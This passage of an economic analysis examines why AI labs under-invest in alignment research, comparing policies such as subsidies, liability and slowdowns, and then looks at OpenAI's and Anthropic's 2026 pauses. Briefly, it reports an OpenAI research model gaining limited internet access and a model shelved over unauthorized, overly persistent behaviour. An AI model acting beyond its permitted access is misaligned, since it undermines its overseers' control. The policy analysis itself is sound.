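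Amodei also says that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points to follow its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes does not. This suggests that w is above zero, but estimating how far above would require a record of what each choice cost and whom it benefited.

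### What each explanation predicts

Which policies would increase alignment research depends on which explanation of the shortfall is true. Each column of the table shows the case where only one explanation is true. "Scarce chips" includes the race with competitors that makes the chips so valuable.

| Change | Required return too high | Benefit goes to others | Scarce chips | Returns cannot be calculated |
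|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper capital | More slow research of every kind | Little change | Little change until chip supply grows | Little change in the vaguest projects |
| Subsidy for alignment research | More | More | More if paid in chips, less if paid in cash | Somewhat more, since the lab risks less |
| Wider liability for harm | Little change if the harm is years away | More, up to what the lab can pay | More if competitors are liable too | Little change until someone can price the risk |
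| Joint funding by labs | Little change | More | More if labs also pool chips | Somewhat more, since each lab risks less |
| Industry-wide slowdown | No more, and perhaps less, because returns come later | Little change | More | More if the extra time produces evidence |

Cheaper capital is the best test of the hurdle-rate explanation, because under the other explanations it would change little about what labs fund. The test would take time, since hurdle rates adjust slowly to the cost of capital. The explanation would gain support if a lab with cheaper capital started more long-term projects in both alignment and capability research. If only capability research grew, something other than the hurdle rate would be holding back alignment research.

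A successful subsidy would reveal much less about why a lab had refused a project. In the base example, a lab that captures 40% of the benefit and requires a 15% return would accept the project if the government paid 48% of the cost. A lab that captures 20% and requires 5% would accept if the government paid 46%. Without a subsidy, the first lab refuses because its required return is high and the second because its share of the benefit is low. Only the first would respond to cheaper capital. A subsidy is therefore the safer policy for a government that does not know which explanation is right, as long as the lab can get the chips.

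Liability has its strongest effect if labs neglect alignment research because other people would bear the harm. High valuations strengthen this effect, since a lab worth $965 billion has much more to lose than the lab with $50 billion in the earlier example. But a serious accident would destroy much of that value just when victims claimed compensation. Amodei wants to keep companies' existing liability for harm but thinks it is not enough to ensure safety without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees, arguing that "the incentives do not line up."

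The explanations differ most in what they imply about a slowdown. If scarce chips and competition are the obstacle, a slowdown that applies to every lab reduces the profit from capability research and frees chips for alignment. If high hurdle rates are the obstacle, a slowdown worsens under-investment, because it delays the payoff from research on supervising later systems. Suppose a slowdown moves the $400 million benefit from year 2 to year 8. A lab that captures 40% of the benefit and requires a 15% return would then reject a project it would otherwise have funded. A slowdown could still be worthwhile, since it would also postpone the danger.

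### The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their own work in the second half of 2026. These decisions are the closest thing to a test of the table, although slowing work is not the same as investing in alignment research.

#### OpenAI

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's first pause. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The main reasons it gave were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. The company used the time to strengthen its research environments and monitoring.

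OpenAI put no dollar figure on these changes but wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its 20% estimate for monitoring overhead applied only to the work being monitored, not to all the company's computing power. Many projects had to wait for engineers to move them to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. At least in this queue, alignment research came ahead of capability research, in contrast to the Superalignment team's experience with the 20% of computing power it was promised.

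In a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company said this decision put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab holding back alone can fall behind.

During that pause, OpenAI also shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. The company lost whatever the model would have earned. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September and faced strong competition from Anthropic,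 so its flat revenue since then can't be attributed to the shelving alone.

#### Anthropic

In August, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By the end of November it had changed course, and Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).

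Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The required return accounts for little of the cost of such a delay. Suppose the next model will bring Anthropic profits worth $100 billion on its release date. Releasing it six weeks late costs $1.1 billion if Anthropic requires 10% a year and $2.5 billion if it requires 25%. If the delay also let a competitor take a tenth of the profits, that would cost $10 billion.

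The delay may set Anthropic back less than it seems, because the company's other research continues. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Another of Anthropic's measures, a trial rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, has a larger effect in the same model. If Anthropic kept that rule throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later.

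Commenters on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. One suspected that the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that it was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability research to alignment and safety. That transfer bears more directly on under-investment than the delay does, because it changes what the company's scarcest staff work on.

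#### Why these episodes cannot separate the explanations

A lower required return probably does not explain Anthropic's change of course between August and November. Its hurdle rate, if it has one, probably did not change much in three months, and its financial results got worse. There are other possible explanations. OpenAI had already slowed down, so Anthropic lost less of its lead by delaying, which is consistent with the race models. Better security protects Anthropic's own property, so the company would capture much of the benefit of that part of the work. Its leaders may also have become more worried about risks that nobody can calculate.

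OpenAI's pauses are just as hard to interpret. A lab with a very high required return could still stop for two weeks to prevent another break-in, because the benefit is immediate. Axios quoted Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom, who argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the pause had a private return, keeping staff, that was unrelated to alignment methods. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Because so much was changing at once, the pauses are consistent with almost any account of the labs' motives.

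The pauses also do not show which alignment projects the labs turned down. A record of rejected projects would be more useful if it listed each project's cost, the number of chips the project needed, and how much the lab expected to earn from it and when. An outsider could then work out which projects had an MEC between the lab's cost of capital and its hurdle rate, and which the lab would still have rejected at a lower hurdle rate because their MEC was too low or it lacked the chips.
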